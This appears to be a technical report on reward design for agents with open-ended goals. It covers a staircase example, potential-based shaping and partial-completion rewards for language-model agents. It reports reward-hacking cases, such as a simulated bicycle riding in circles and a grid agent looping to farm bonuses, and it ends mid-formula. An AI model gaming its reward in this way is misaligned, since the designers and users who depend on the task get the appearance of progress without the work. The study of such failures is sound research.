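# Designing agents that value progress toward goals they may never reach

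## Open-ended goals and the ways to score an agent that pursues them

An open-ended goal is one that an agent may never complete, such as understanding a field of science, keeping a computer system healthy, or proving a theorem that may turn out to be false. People judge their work on such goals by how much progress they have made. Designers of artificial agents have to express that judgement as a formula, because they usually give a learning program its goal through a reward, a number the program receives when it does what they want. An agent with an open-ended goal may never receive a reward for finishing, so the designer has to decide what else, if anything, to reward.

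Two conjectures in mathematics are a good example. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one can walk along the edges of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions) from any corner to any other in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls the open online collaboration he ran in 2010 to prove or disprove it. He ran another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns how large a collection of sets can get before several of them must overlap in one common core. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released papers that proved the sunflower conjecture and disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

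Suppose someone had set two agents to work in 2016, one to prove each conjecture, with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. One task was possible and the other impossible, but both agents could have scored only zeros for years. Asking experts would not have helped much. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers in the field expected the Hirsch conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way.

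One could tell the agent to settle the conjecture instead of proving it, so that a disproof counts too. The goal is then no longer impossible, but it is still uncertain whether the agent will reach it. Huiberts puts the smallest polyhedron in the disproof in dimension 10^(10^19), so an agent that built and measured polyhedra one by one would never have reached it. Other counterexamples are tiny. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that a certain class of polynomial maps can always be reversed, and Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes a three-dimensional counterexample short enough for a single post on X. It disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two, but the original two-dimensional question is still open. So an agent working on an open problem may be one line away from a solution, far from one, or looking for one that doesn't exist,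 and it often has no good way to tell which.

### Three kinds of open-ended goal

Some open-ended goals have a definite end state that is probably out of reach. A proof is one example, since everyone agrees on what would count as having one. For a more everyday example, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, plan routes for a robot that has to visit every office in a building for a security check. If a door is closed, the robot cannot visit every office, but its owners still want it to check as many of the others as it can.

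Other goals have no upper limit. However well an agent understands a field, it could understand it better. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent with such a goal is making enough progress, or any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the examples of a research department that aims to make "progress" without knowing in advance what it will produce, and a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem but does not yet know which one.

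Some goals require an agent to maintain a condition continuously. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls these invariant goals and contrasts them with transient goals, which direct the agent to a specific target. For example, a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart has done well so far if the pole is still standing, but it never finishes. A self-driving car has both kinds of goal, since it drives to a destination and has to stay safe all the way there. It needs both because it could stay safe by never leaving the garage, and it might hit someone if its only goal were to reach the destination.

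AI research also uses "open-ended" in another sense. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) applies the term to environments with no fixed end state or time limit, and to agents that come up with their own immediate goals inside them. In this report, an agent with an open-ended goal need not choose its own goals. Someone has assigned it a goal that it may never reach.

### A staircase

A toy example can explain the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. A climber starts on step 0 of a staircase with steps numbered 0 to 10. The *state* is the step the climber is on. On each move, the climber picks one of three *actions*: up, down or stay. (On step 0, "down" leaves it where it is.) After each move, it receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go up" or "go up as far as step 5,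 then stay".

The top is a *terminal state*, so reaching it ends the episode (one complete run), and the climber gets no more reward after that. The *potential*, Φ, measures how far along the climber is. On step n, Φ(n) = n/10, so it runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

To compare policies one has to add up the rewards, and the standard sum gives later rewards less weight. The definition in Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, is the usual one. If R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on, the *return* is

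R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. On the staircase γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 on the first move counts as 1, on the second as 0.9, and on the tenth as 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. Where chance plays a part, one takes the average return over all the ways things could go. The climber's moves always work as intended, so its return is certain. An *optimal policy* is one whose return no other policy beats, and there can be several.

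Discounting gives a climber that arrives early a higher score than one that dawdles. It also helps rank agents whose goals never end. Without discounting, an upkeep agent that earns 1 on every move forever and one that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so the totals can't rank them. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. However, a discounted total has no plain meaning like an expected time to completion. Lacerda and colleagues want to promise things of that kind, so they use undiscounted sums.

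In a second version of the staircase, the door to the top is locked. Choosing "up" from step 9 always leaves the climber on step 9, and the episode never ends. The climber does not know at the start which version it is in. This is a model of the Hirsch agent's position in 2016 that is small enough to calculate.

### Four ways to score the climber

- *Pay only at the top.* The reward is 1 on arrival at step 10 and 0 on every other move. Researchers call a reward like this, which comes only when the whole task is complete, a sparse reward.
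- *Pay the level.* After every move the reward is Φ of the step where the climber now stands: 0.3 for being on step 3, 0.9 for being on step 9, again and again for as long as it is there.
- *Pay the change.* The reward is Φ(new step) − Φ(old step), so each step up earns 0.1, each step down costs 0.1, and staying put earns nothing.
- *Accept anything above a threshold.* This one has no running total. Say that step 7 or higher is good enough: a policy that gets the climber there and keeps it there, or takes it on to the top, passes, and any other policy fails.

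These are the results for a few simple policies.

| Policy | Pay at the top | Pay the level | Pay the change | Step 7 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up, door open | 0.387 | 3.03 | 0.651 | pass |
| Up to step 9 and no further, by choice or because the door is locked | 0 | 6.13 | 0.613 | pass |
| Up to step 5, then stay | 0 | 4.10 | 0.410 | fail |
| Stay on step 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail |

In the change column, a climber that goes straight up earns 0.1 on each of ten moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.651. If it stops at step 9, the sum has one term fewer and equals 1 − 0.9⁹.

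In the lower three rows, the level column is ten times the change column because pay-the-level keeps rewarding height after the climber gains it. When the climber gains one step, it receives 0.1 once under pay-the-change, but under pay-the-level it receives an extra 0.1 on that move and on every later move for as long as it keeps the height. With a discount of 0.9, receiving 0.1 on every move forever is worth ten times as much as receiving it once. Losing height works the same way with the sign reversed. The two scorings therefore rank all policies identically in an episode that never ends.

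When the door is open, the two scoring methods favor different behavior, because reaching the top ends the episode and stops the level rewards. Under level rewards, a climber that finishes gets 3.03, while one that stops halfway, on step 5, and stays there forever gets 4.10. Under change rewards, a climber has already received all its rewards by the time it reaches the top, so it loses nothing when the episode ends, and finishing is the best it can do.

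### What a locked door does to each scoring

With the door locked, pay-at-the-top gives every policy a return of 0, whether the climber reaches step 9, sits on step 0 or wanders up and down at random. By the definition above, all of these policies are optimal, even though the designer wanted the climber to get as high as it could. Training on this reward would accomplish nothing either, since a learning algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely and here no behaviour scores higher than any other.

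This problem differs from the better-known one of sparse rewards, where a reward exists but the agent may fail to find it. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, notes that if you reward animals or children only for completing a complicated task, you may never give a reward, because random behaviour may never complete it. The slides recommend rewarding the stages. A dog learning to fetch your slippers first gets a treat for going into the closet, later for going near the slippers, and so on. On the open staircase, a climber that picks its moves at random goes straight up in its first ten moves about once in 59,000 attempts (3¹⁰ = 59,049). Progress is slow, but the climber will eventually reach the top and then have a reward to learn from. Patience or a good hint can solve that problem. Neither helps with a locked door, because there the objective gives the policies the same score,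 so even an agent with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of the staircase would have no reason to climb.

The other scoring methods still work. Rewarding the agent's level or its change in level still makes "up to step 9, then stay" the best policy. The threshold still separates the climbers that reach step 7 from those that do not, though it treats steps 7, 8 and 9 as equally good.

Real experiments have the same problem. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) includes test environments in which part of the task was impossible. In one, an agent had to collect coffee and mail and deliver them to an office that it could not enter. In another, it had to touch coloured balls, some of which were missing. The success rate was zero for every method in every trial, so it could not show which method was better. The comparison had to use a second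 measure, which gave 1 point for each sub-goal and showed clear differences between the methods. Tasks without an end point can also need a measure other than success. *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017) deals with robots for which every available policy has zero probability of satisfying the task, but it is still worth finding the policies that violate the specification least often.

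Rewarding an agent only when it reaches its goal fails for the other two kinds of open-ended goal. If a goal has no upper limit, the agent never reaches it and never gets a reward. In an upkeep goal, the agent starts at a high level and has to keep working to stay there. The natural choice is to reward the level itself, so that perfect upkeep at Φ = 1 earns 10 in total and anything worse earns less. Rewarding the change in level also works, but a perfect agent then earns exactly 0, and only a careless agent's losses distinguish the two.

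When the agent can reach the end, rewarding it only there still leaves the least room for misunderstanding. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Rewarding it only for winning rules out that mistake. Lacerda and colleagues try to keep this advantage by ranking their objectives. Their robot first maximises the probability of finishing the whole task. Among the policies that do equally well on that, it picks the one that makes the most progress, and it breaks any remaining ties by choosing the lowest cost. They put finishing first because the policy that makes the most progress on average may reliably get close to the end but have no chance of reaching it. On the locked staircase, every policy has zero probability of finishing, so the second objective decides and the climber goes up to step 9.

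### Reward in training and what an agent values

In planning like that of Lacerda and colleagues, the program uses a model of the building to compute the policy that maximises the stated objective. Training is less direct, because the agent acts, the designer's code computes a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make whatever behaviour came before a high reward more likely. The agent may then be deployed where there is no reward signal.

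The reward used in training is therefore distinct from what the agent values, in the sense of what it steers towards when circumstances change. A climber trained on the open staircase with pay-at-the-top might have learned the habit of going up, the aim of standing on step 10, or the aim of collecting the reward. All three produce the same ten moves, so one would have to change the staircase to find out which it learned. Whether trained agents come to value their reward is disputed, and a later section discusses this. Until then, the report treats agents as if they maximised their reward, so that one can work out what a given reward would encourage.

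That leaves four designs to compare. The first keeps the reward for finishing and uses progress only to guide the agent toward it, through potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The second rewards partial completion in its own right. The third, which grew out of research on curiosity, rewards the agent's own learning and has no counterpart among the four scoring methods above. The fourth sets a level that counts as good enough. Disputes over these designs concern whether an agent can fake progress, whether valuing progress gives it a reason not to finish, and what either problem would mean for an agent that runs for a long time.

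## Progress as a guide to the goal: potential-based shaping

A designer who cares only about the end state may still want to reward progress to speed up training, but such rewards are easy to get wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward during the half of each circle when it was heading toward the goal and lost none during the other half.

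Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reduced the problem to a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Their agent earned a reward at the goal, plus 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead there. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, it got worse with practice because it had learned that it could collect the extra reward repeatedly by moving right, moving left without penalty, and moving right again.

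The bonus in both cases was a reasonable guess about what progress looks like. Even a reasonable guess can be wrong, which is the best argument for rewarding only the end state. We can determine whether a proof is complete, but how close half a proof is to a whole one is a matter of opinion. If the designer puts that opinion into the reward, any errors in it shape what the agent learns to do. It would be better to give the agent the opinion as advice, in a form that cannot change which behaviour is best.

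### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found such a form. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. Every policy that is optimal with the addition is then optimal without it, and the other way round. This is potential-based shaping.

The proof needs only addition. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃. With the usual discounting, the first three shaping rewards add up to

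[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). These terms cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After any number of moves T, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) still depends on the state the agent has reached, but it eventually vanishes. If the episode goes on forever and Φ is bounded, γᵀ shrinks the term to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the terminal state's potential to zero, for reasons given below. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, and nothing the agent does after the start can change that. This holds for every run, so it also holds for averages over runs. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies. Klassen points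 out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters in practice because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

On the staircase, where Φ(n) = n/10 and γ = 0.9, a move from step 8 to step 9 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.01. The move back earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.18, and since it comes one move later it counts as −0.162. The round trip returns −0.152. A climber that repeats it forever gets

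−0.152 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = −0.8

which is −Φ of the step it started on. A climber that simply sits on step 8 loses 0.08 on every move, and that also comes to −0.8. Every endless policy that starts there has the same total.

The γ in front of Φ(s′) makes a large difference. The "pay the change" scoring in the previous section was Φ(new) − Φ(old), with no γ. That equals the shaping reward F plus (1 − γ)Φ(new), which here is a tenth of the new step's level. This extra term is a small reward for being high up, which potential-based shaping doesn't give, and it is why "pay the change" ranked "up to step 9, then stay" above "stay on step 0".

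Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the form is necessary, but only in a weak sense. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the result in full: if a bonus does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there is some environment and task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. The bonus may be harmless in other environments.

Suppose, for example, that the staircase climber earns 0.1 for each step up and loses nothing for a step down, as with the bicycle. On step 9 with the door open, it can finish and collect 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, or go down and up forever and collect about 0.47. Finishing is better, so the faulty bonus doesn't change the best policy here. But if the reward at the top is cut from 1 to 0.3, finishing brings only 0.4, and the climber does better to go up and down between steps 8 and 9 forever.

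A designer who knows the environment and the task reward can check such sums and may be able to use another kind of bonus, but a designer who doesn't has to use a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to some cases where the designer knows which states can follow which but not how likely each transition is. Potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is sure to keep the best policies, provided that the agent has different actions for reaching different next states.

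### Why the potential has to be zero at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which shaping changes the best choice because the final states have nonzero potentials. An agent can end the episode in one of two states, the first with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped reward is γ × 1,000 for the first and 100 + γ × 10 for the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, an agent maximizing shaped reward should choose the first, even though it gives no actual reward.

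An agent gains shaping reward when it enters a high-potential state and has to give it back when it leaves. If the episode ends in that state, the agent never leaves, so it keeps the reward. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but that does not help, since the same difference in potential could occur one state before the end. Setting the final state's potential to zero works because the agent then gives back, on the last move, all it has collected.

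For the staircase, this means Φ(10), which was 1 in the previous section, must be 0. A climber that goes straight up then earns 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and so on, down to 0.01 for the move to step 9. These nine rewards total 0.349 after discounting. The last move earns the task reward of 1 and loses the potential of 0.9, which leaves 0.1, or 0.039 after discounting. The total is 0.387, exactly what the climber gets without shaping. Shaping therefore gives the climber part of the final reward early. A climber that stays on step 9 loses 0.09 per move, which brings its discounted total down toward 0.

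The rule can look odd when potentials are negative, as they are if the designer uses minus the distance to the goal, because the agent then gains from any ending, including death. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows this in a small grid world with a strip of lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway along the route earns about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. The shaping rewards over the whole episode add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has just started learning sees the 0.5 first.

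The designer must also decide what happens to the potential when a run reaches its time limit. Grześ sets it to zero wherever a run stops, including when the designer cuts the run off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged when time runs out. With a limit of 324 moves and γ = 0.99, they calculate that the agent keeps at most about 4% of the largest potential. The next section covers training methods that deliberately let the agent keep the final potential.

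### A hint that experience overwrites

Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return the agent will get if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts well afterwards. The table starts with some set of numbers, often zeros, and the program corrects them as it learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its initial Q-values are higher than the first's by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The paper proves that if the two have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their tables at every step. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so the differences between those actions' Q-values are the same in both tables. Almost all the usual ways of choosing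 actions depend only on these differences, so the two learners also behave alike.

On the staircase, the second learner starts with an estimate of 0.8 for each action on step 8. When it goes up, it reaches a step with estimates of 0.9, which are worth 0.81 after discounting. Its estimate for "up" was therefore 0.01 too low, and it raises that estimate by a fraction of the difference. If it had stayed, the estimate would have been 0.08 too high, and if it had gone down, 0.17 too high. These differences, +0.01, −0.08 and −0.17, are exactly the shaping rewards for the three moves.

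The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent revises with experience. A bad measure of progress can waste time but cannot change the agent's goal, which is what someone who cares only about the end state should want.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* by training simulated robot arms to press buttons, open doors and turn on burners. A small vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, labelled which of two images was closer to the goal. The researchers trained a potential on these labels and compared it with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that turns such labels directly into rewards. They added the task reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. The potential sped up learning on all five tasks in the main comparison, while RL-VLM-F hindered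 learning on three of them.

On two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model's judgements were right 48% and 49% of the time. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. Agents trained with shaping still did no worse than those trained on the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set, and did 20 training runs at each setting on the door task. Agents given mostly wrong labels tended to fall behind at first, but they still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong.

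### When the agent never arrives

For an open-ended goal, though, the theorem's strength is also a weakness. On the locked staircase, the task reward is zero for every policy, and shaping adds −Φ(start) to each of them. A climber that starts at the bottom, where Φ is 0, gets 0 whether it goes up to step 9 and stays there, goes up and down between two steps, or never moves. The designer has supplied a good measure of progress, but an ideal agent is as indifferent among these policies as it was without one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward, since shaping cannot create it.

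How much this matters depends on the kind of goal. If a goal has no upper limit, there is no end state for the potential to lead to. An upkeep goal is easier because the task reward can distinguish good upkeep from bad, and shaping can help the agent learn the difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues noticed that even a faulty bonus does less damage with this kind of goal. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and gave it a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. Getting stuck in a rewarding loop was not so bad, since the task was to keep going as long as possible. But an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus, so the bonus favoured some wobbling.

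The objection is strongest for goals with a definite end state that is out of reach, but even then an agent that thinks it might reach the end state is not indifferent. If the climber thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the door is open, going up has an expected return of 0.0039 and sitting still has 0, so it should go up. An ideal agent assigned to prove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2016, when the conjecture was still unresolved, would have had the same reason to try. The agent loses this reason once it learns that the end state is impossible. For example, the office-checking robot, if rewarded only for a complete round, would have no reason to check the remaining offices after finding one locked.

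Another reply is that real learners, unlike ideal ones, start from guesses and correct them slowly, so a hint may keep influencing their choices even though it doesn't change the final ranking of policies. Wiewiora's result lets us check this on the locked staircase. The climber starts with an estimate of n/10 for each action on step n and gets no shaping rewards. It then recalculates the whole table in rounds, replacing each estimate with 0.9 times the best estimate on the step the action leads to.

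After one round, the climber on step 9 still prefers staying (0.81) to going down (0.72). After two rounds, both estimates are 0.729, because the climber could come back up from step 8. The indifference then spreads down the staircase by one step per round. After the tenth round, every action on every step has the same estimate, 0.314, so the hint no longer favors any action. From then on, the estimates shrink together toward zero.

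An actual learner takes longer because it corrects its estimates gradually and only for the states it visits, but it reaches the same result if it keeps exploring. So the reply is right only about the early part of training. If the designer stops training early, the agent may climb as high as it can, but with more training on the same task it may wander instead. It would be strange to rely on stopping at the right moment, particularly for an agent that keeps learning while it works.

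### What the hint does for real learners

Where the goal is within reach, the hint does steer real learners, though not always in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper tests what should be the perfect potential. On a 25-by-25 grid, they set Φ to the best return obtainable from each state, so that every optimal move had a shaped reward of exactly zero and every mistake a negative one. With Q-values that started at 0, the agent quickly found a good route. With starting values of −1 or 1, it did not settle on one within 100,000 steps. When the values start at −1, the first action the agent tries turns out better than estimated, even if it is a mistake, so the agent keeps repeating it. Starting at 1 makes every action turn out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all.

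Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a neural network that sees only a small patch of the grid around it. They trained it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in 160 runs, and registered the conditions and statistical tests in advance. The theorem is about the total over an episode, but PPO is affected by more than that total because it learns from single steps and short stretches of experience. In the world with lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance had no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training, as expected given the 0.5 for stepping into it. They also ran 20 agents with a bonus like the bicycle's, which rewards approach but does not penalize retreat, and none learned the task.

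Some of the failures remain unexplained. In a second world, with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-route potential and the smaller field of view moved in loops and never learned. One possible cause was a side effect of negative potentials, which give the agent a tiny reward for every move far from the goal, even turning on the spot. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still brought a penalty instead, but the agents kept looping.

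In most tasks nobody can write down the length of the shortest route, so researchers increasingly learn the potential from data. The theorem may then no longer apply. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods in which the guidance changes during training, and notes that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential. Later work extended the guarantee to some changing potentials, but it doesn't cover every method. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential while the agent learns, and believed that it kept the best policies. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with an inferior policy. When they corrected the method, good advice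 no longer sped up learning. They got better results by using the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions directly, then gradually reducing the bias to zero.

People who train language models mostly borrow the idea of shaping without its guarantee that the best policies stay the same. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes exact shaping as rarely practical in complex environments, where nobody knows the true potential. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models on proofs that a computer checks line by line, uses the formula as a model of good feedback and does not claim the guarantee. The theorem holds for any potential that depends only on the state, however inaccurate, so the lack of a true potential, which both papers mention, is not the real obstacle. The harder requirement is keeping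 the potential dependent only on the state when the measure of progress depends on what the agent itself writes, a problem that a later section discusses.

Some of the best recent results with learned potentials come from robotics. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on its task from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way to train such a model is to label each image in recordings of successful attempts with the fraction of time elapsed. The model then learns that progress always goes up. If the robot drops a cup halfway to the shelf, the model's progress estimate may still rise, and the robot receives a reward for dropping it.

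There is clearly less progress after the cup has fallen than just before, even though nobody can say exactly how much remains. Nie and colleagues used this kind of comparison to train their progress model. Starting from about 100,000 recordings of real robots, they had people and a language model mark where a robot stalled, lost progress or recovered. They then trained the progress model to score the images around those points in the right order. They kept the time labels for smooth successes, and those labels set the scale. During the robot's own training, they froze the model, used its estimates as the potential and set the potential to zero at terminal states.

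On 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation benchmarks, average success was 44.4% with the task reward alone and 62.5% with shaping, given the same starting policy and the same amount of practice. On real robot arms, average success rose after 30 minutes of training from 23.3% to 60.0% on three tasks that involved inserting a part precisely, and from 66.7% to 90.0% on three easier ones.

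The gain depended on the quality of the hint. In a separate comparison on four of the simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues found that success averaged over training was 19.6% with a potential trained on time labels alone and 36.7% with one trained on both time labels and ordering. A model trained further on ordering alone put the images in the right order more often than either, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 on average within a run, so the rewards were probably too small to be useful. On one group of ten tasks, robots trained with Robometer, another learned model of progress, succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 66% for robots trained with the task reward alone.

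In all of these tasks, the potential guided the robot toward a goal it had a real chance of reaching. With the task reward alone, the robot's success rates on the four groups of simulated tasks were between 27% and 66%.

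## Progress as part of the goal: reward for partial completion

If a locked door keeps a climber from the top, potential-based shaping gives it no lasting reason to climb. The obvious remedy is to let the climber keep some of the reward for each step. It then aims to reach the top or, if it can't, to get as high as possible. This changes the goal, which shaping was meant to avoid, but the designer may want that change for a task like the office robot's security round.

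Even designers who care only about finished work have a practical reason to reward partial completion, because an agent that almost never finishes learns almost nothing from a reward for finishing. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *TEV* when they trained language models to carry out long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a sales database from six months of messy retail data. The agent types up to 64 commands in training, then submits its files to a strict pass-or-fail checker. An untrained model with 27 billion parameters, given one attempt per task, passed 3.2% of the time.

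### Why training stalls when every attempt fails

Hu's team used group-relative training, a common method for such agents. The model makes several attempts at the same task, called rollouts, and the training program compares their rewards. In GRPO, the best-known version, each rollout gets the score

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program then makes the actions in rollouts with positive scores more likely and those in rollouts with negative scores less likely.

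If only passing earns a reward and every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards equal the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. When each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G rollouts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is 66% for p = 0.05 and 92% for p = 0.01. Larger groups help slowly. With 16 rollouts and p = 0.05, 44% of groups still fail entirely. Hu and colleagues trained with groups of 24, and on a task that the model passes 3% of the time, 48% of those groups would fail entirely.

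Many training programs discard such groups and draw new ones. This wastes little compute if the groups are rare, but on long tasks they are most common at the start of training, when the model is weakest. A group of eight attempts with one pass has a milder form of the same problem. The seven failures all get the same negative score, whether the agent was one table short of a finished database or had done nothing.

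Learning from complete success alone gets harder as tasks get longer. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analysed tasks with n parts, where the agent completes each part with probability p once it has done the parts before it. If only complete success earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p = 0.5 and 20 parts, that factor is about 1/1,000. If the reward is the share of parts completed, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, or about 0.22 for 20 parts.

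To see the problem on real rollouts, Hu and colleagues generated 12 versions of the retail task and had both the untrained model and a trained one attempt each version eight times. None of the 192 rollouts passed, so a reward for passing would have provided no training signal. Yet within every group of eight, the rollouts made different amounts of progress. In one group, two submitted incomplete databases, five reached the text limit, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

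### Measuring progress against a hidden answer

Rewarding these differences requires a way to grade unfinished work. Hu's team built each task starting from its answer. A program generates a complete and correct set of data, writes it out as the files the agent will see, then damages the files and records how.

In one example, the agent has to reconstruct a fictitious company's accounts. The company has $246 million in cash. Its original annual report gives $239 million, an amendment changes that to $243 million, a quarterly report gives $230 million, and only a refiled data feed gives the correct figure. A policy document explains which source takes precedence, so there is one right answer. The program that wrote the filings had that answer before it wrote any of them.

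The program also has the correct result of each stage along the way. Each task has a set of checkpoints, typically eight, with weights that add up to 1. A scorer grades each checkpoint from 0 to 1. If any earlier checkpoint that it depends on has a lower grade, the scorer uses that lower grade instead. The potential is the weighted sum

Φ(s) = Σ weight of checkpoint × lowest grade among it and its prerequisites

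Suppose the monthly totals depend on the sales table. If the table is 40% right and the totals are completely right, the totals count as 40% right. If the table is entirely wrong, the totals earn nothing. This stops the agent from earning credit for late stages that rest on bad early ones. If the agent overwrites a correct table with a bad one, the potential falls.

### Keeping the final potential

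After each turn, the agent receives 0.25 times the change in potential. If it passes, it receives 1 more at the end. The potential starts at 0 and there is no discounting, so the changes add up to the final potential and the whole rollout earns

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + λΦ(final state), with λ = 0.25

Potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero, so the extra rewards would add up to zero in every rollout. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential because they want to change the objective. If they set it to zero, all the rollouts in a failed group would again have the same total reward, and training would stall.

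On the staircase, with a limit on the number of moves and no discounting, the climber now earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for ending on step 9, 0.125 for ending on step 5 and nothing for staying at the bottom when the door is locked. When the door is open, it earns 1.25 for reaching the top. The climber goes upstairs in both cases under the same reward, so the designer doesn't have to know whether the door is locked.

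Within any single rollout, passing still earns more than partial progress alone. The potential is 1 whenever the agent passes, so a pass earns 1.25 and a failure earns at most 0.25. The agent can therefore never gain by giving up a certain pass for more partial credit.

Fu and colleagues prove a similar result for mathematical reasoning. They give a language model one point for each intermediate result from a reference solution that it reaches. A correct final answer earns all the points, so the model loses nothing by solving the problem another way. If some policy reaches the answer with certainty, the best policies under this reward are also the best under a reward for correct answers alone. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give much the same condition for a reward like Hu's, which leaves the best policies unchanged when the task is solvable.

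An open-ended goal may not meet that condition. If no policy can reach the end, only the reward for partial completion favours the policies that get furthest. If even the best policies reach the end only some of the time, the two rewards may rank policies differently.

### When the less successful policy wins

Suppose one agent passes 10% of the time and otherwise almost finishes. Its average reward is about 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.35. Another agent passes 20% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, so its average is 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. The first agent earns more reward on average, although it passes half as often.

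Hu and colleagues work out how large such a reversal can be. If a policy passes with probability p and its failing rollouts end with an average potential of Φ̄, its average reward is

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λΦ̄

Let the less successful policy pass with probability p₁ and the more successful one with probability p₂. A reversal is easiest when the first policy's failures are almost complete (Φ̄ = 1) and the second's are empty (Φ̄ = 0). Even then, the first policy wins only if

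p₁(1 + λ) + (1 − p₁)λ > p₂(1 + λ)

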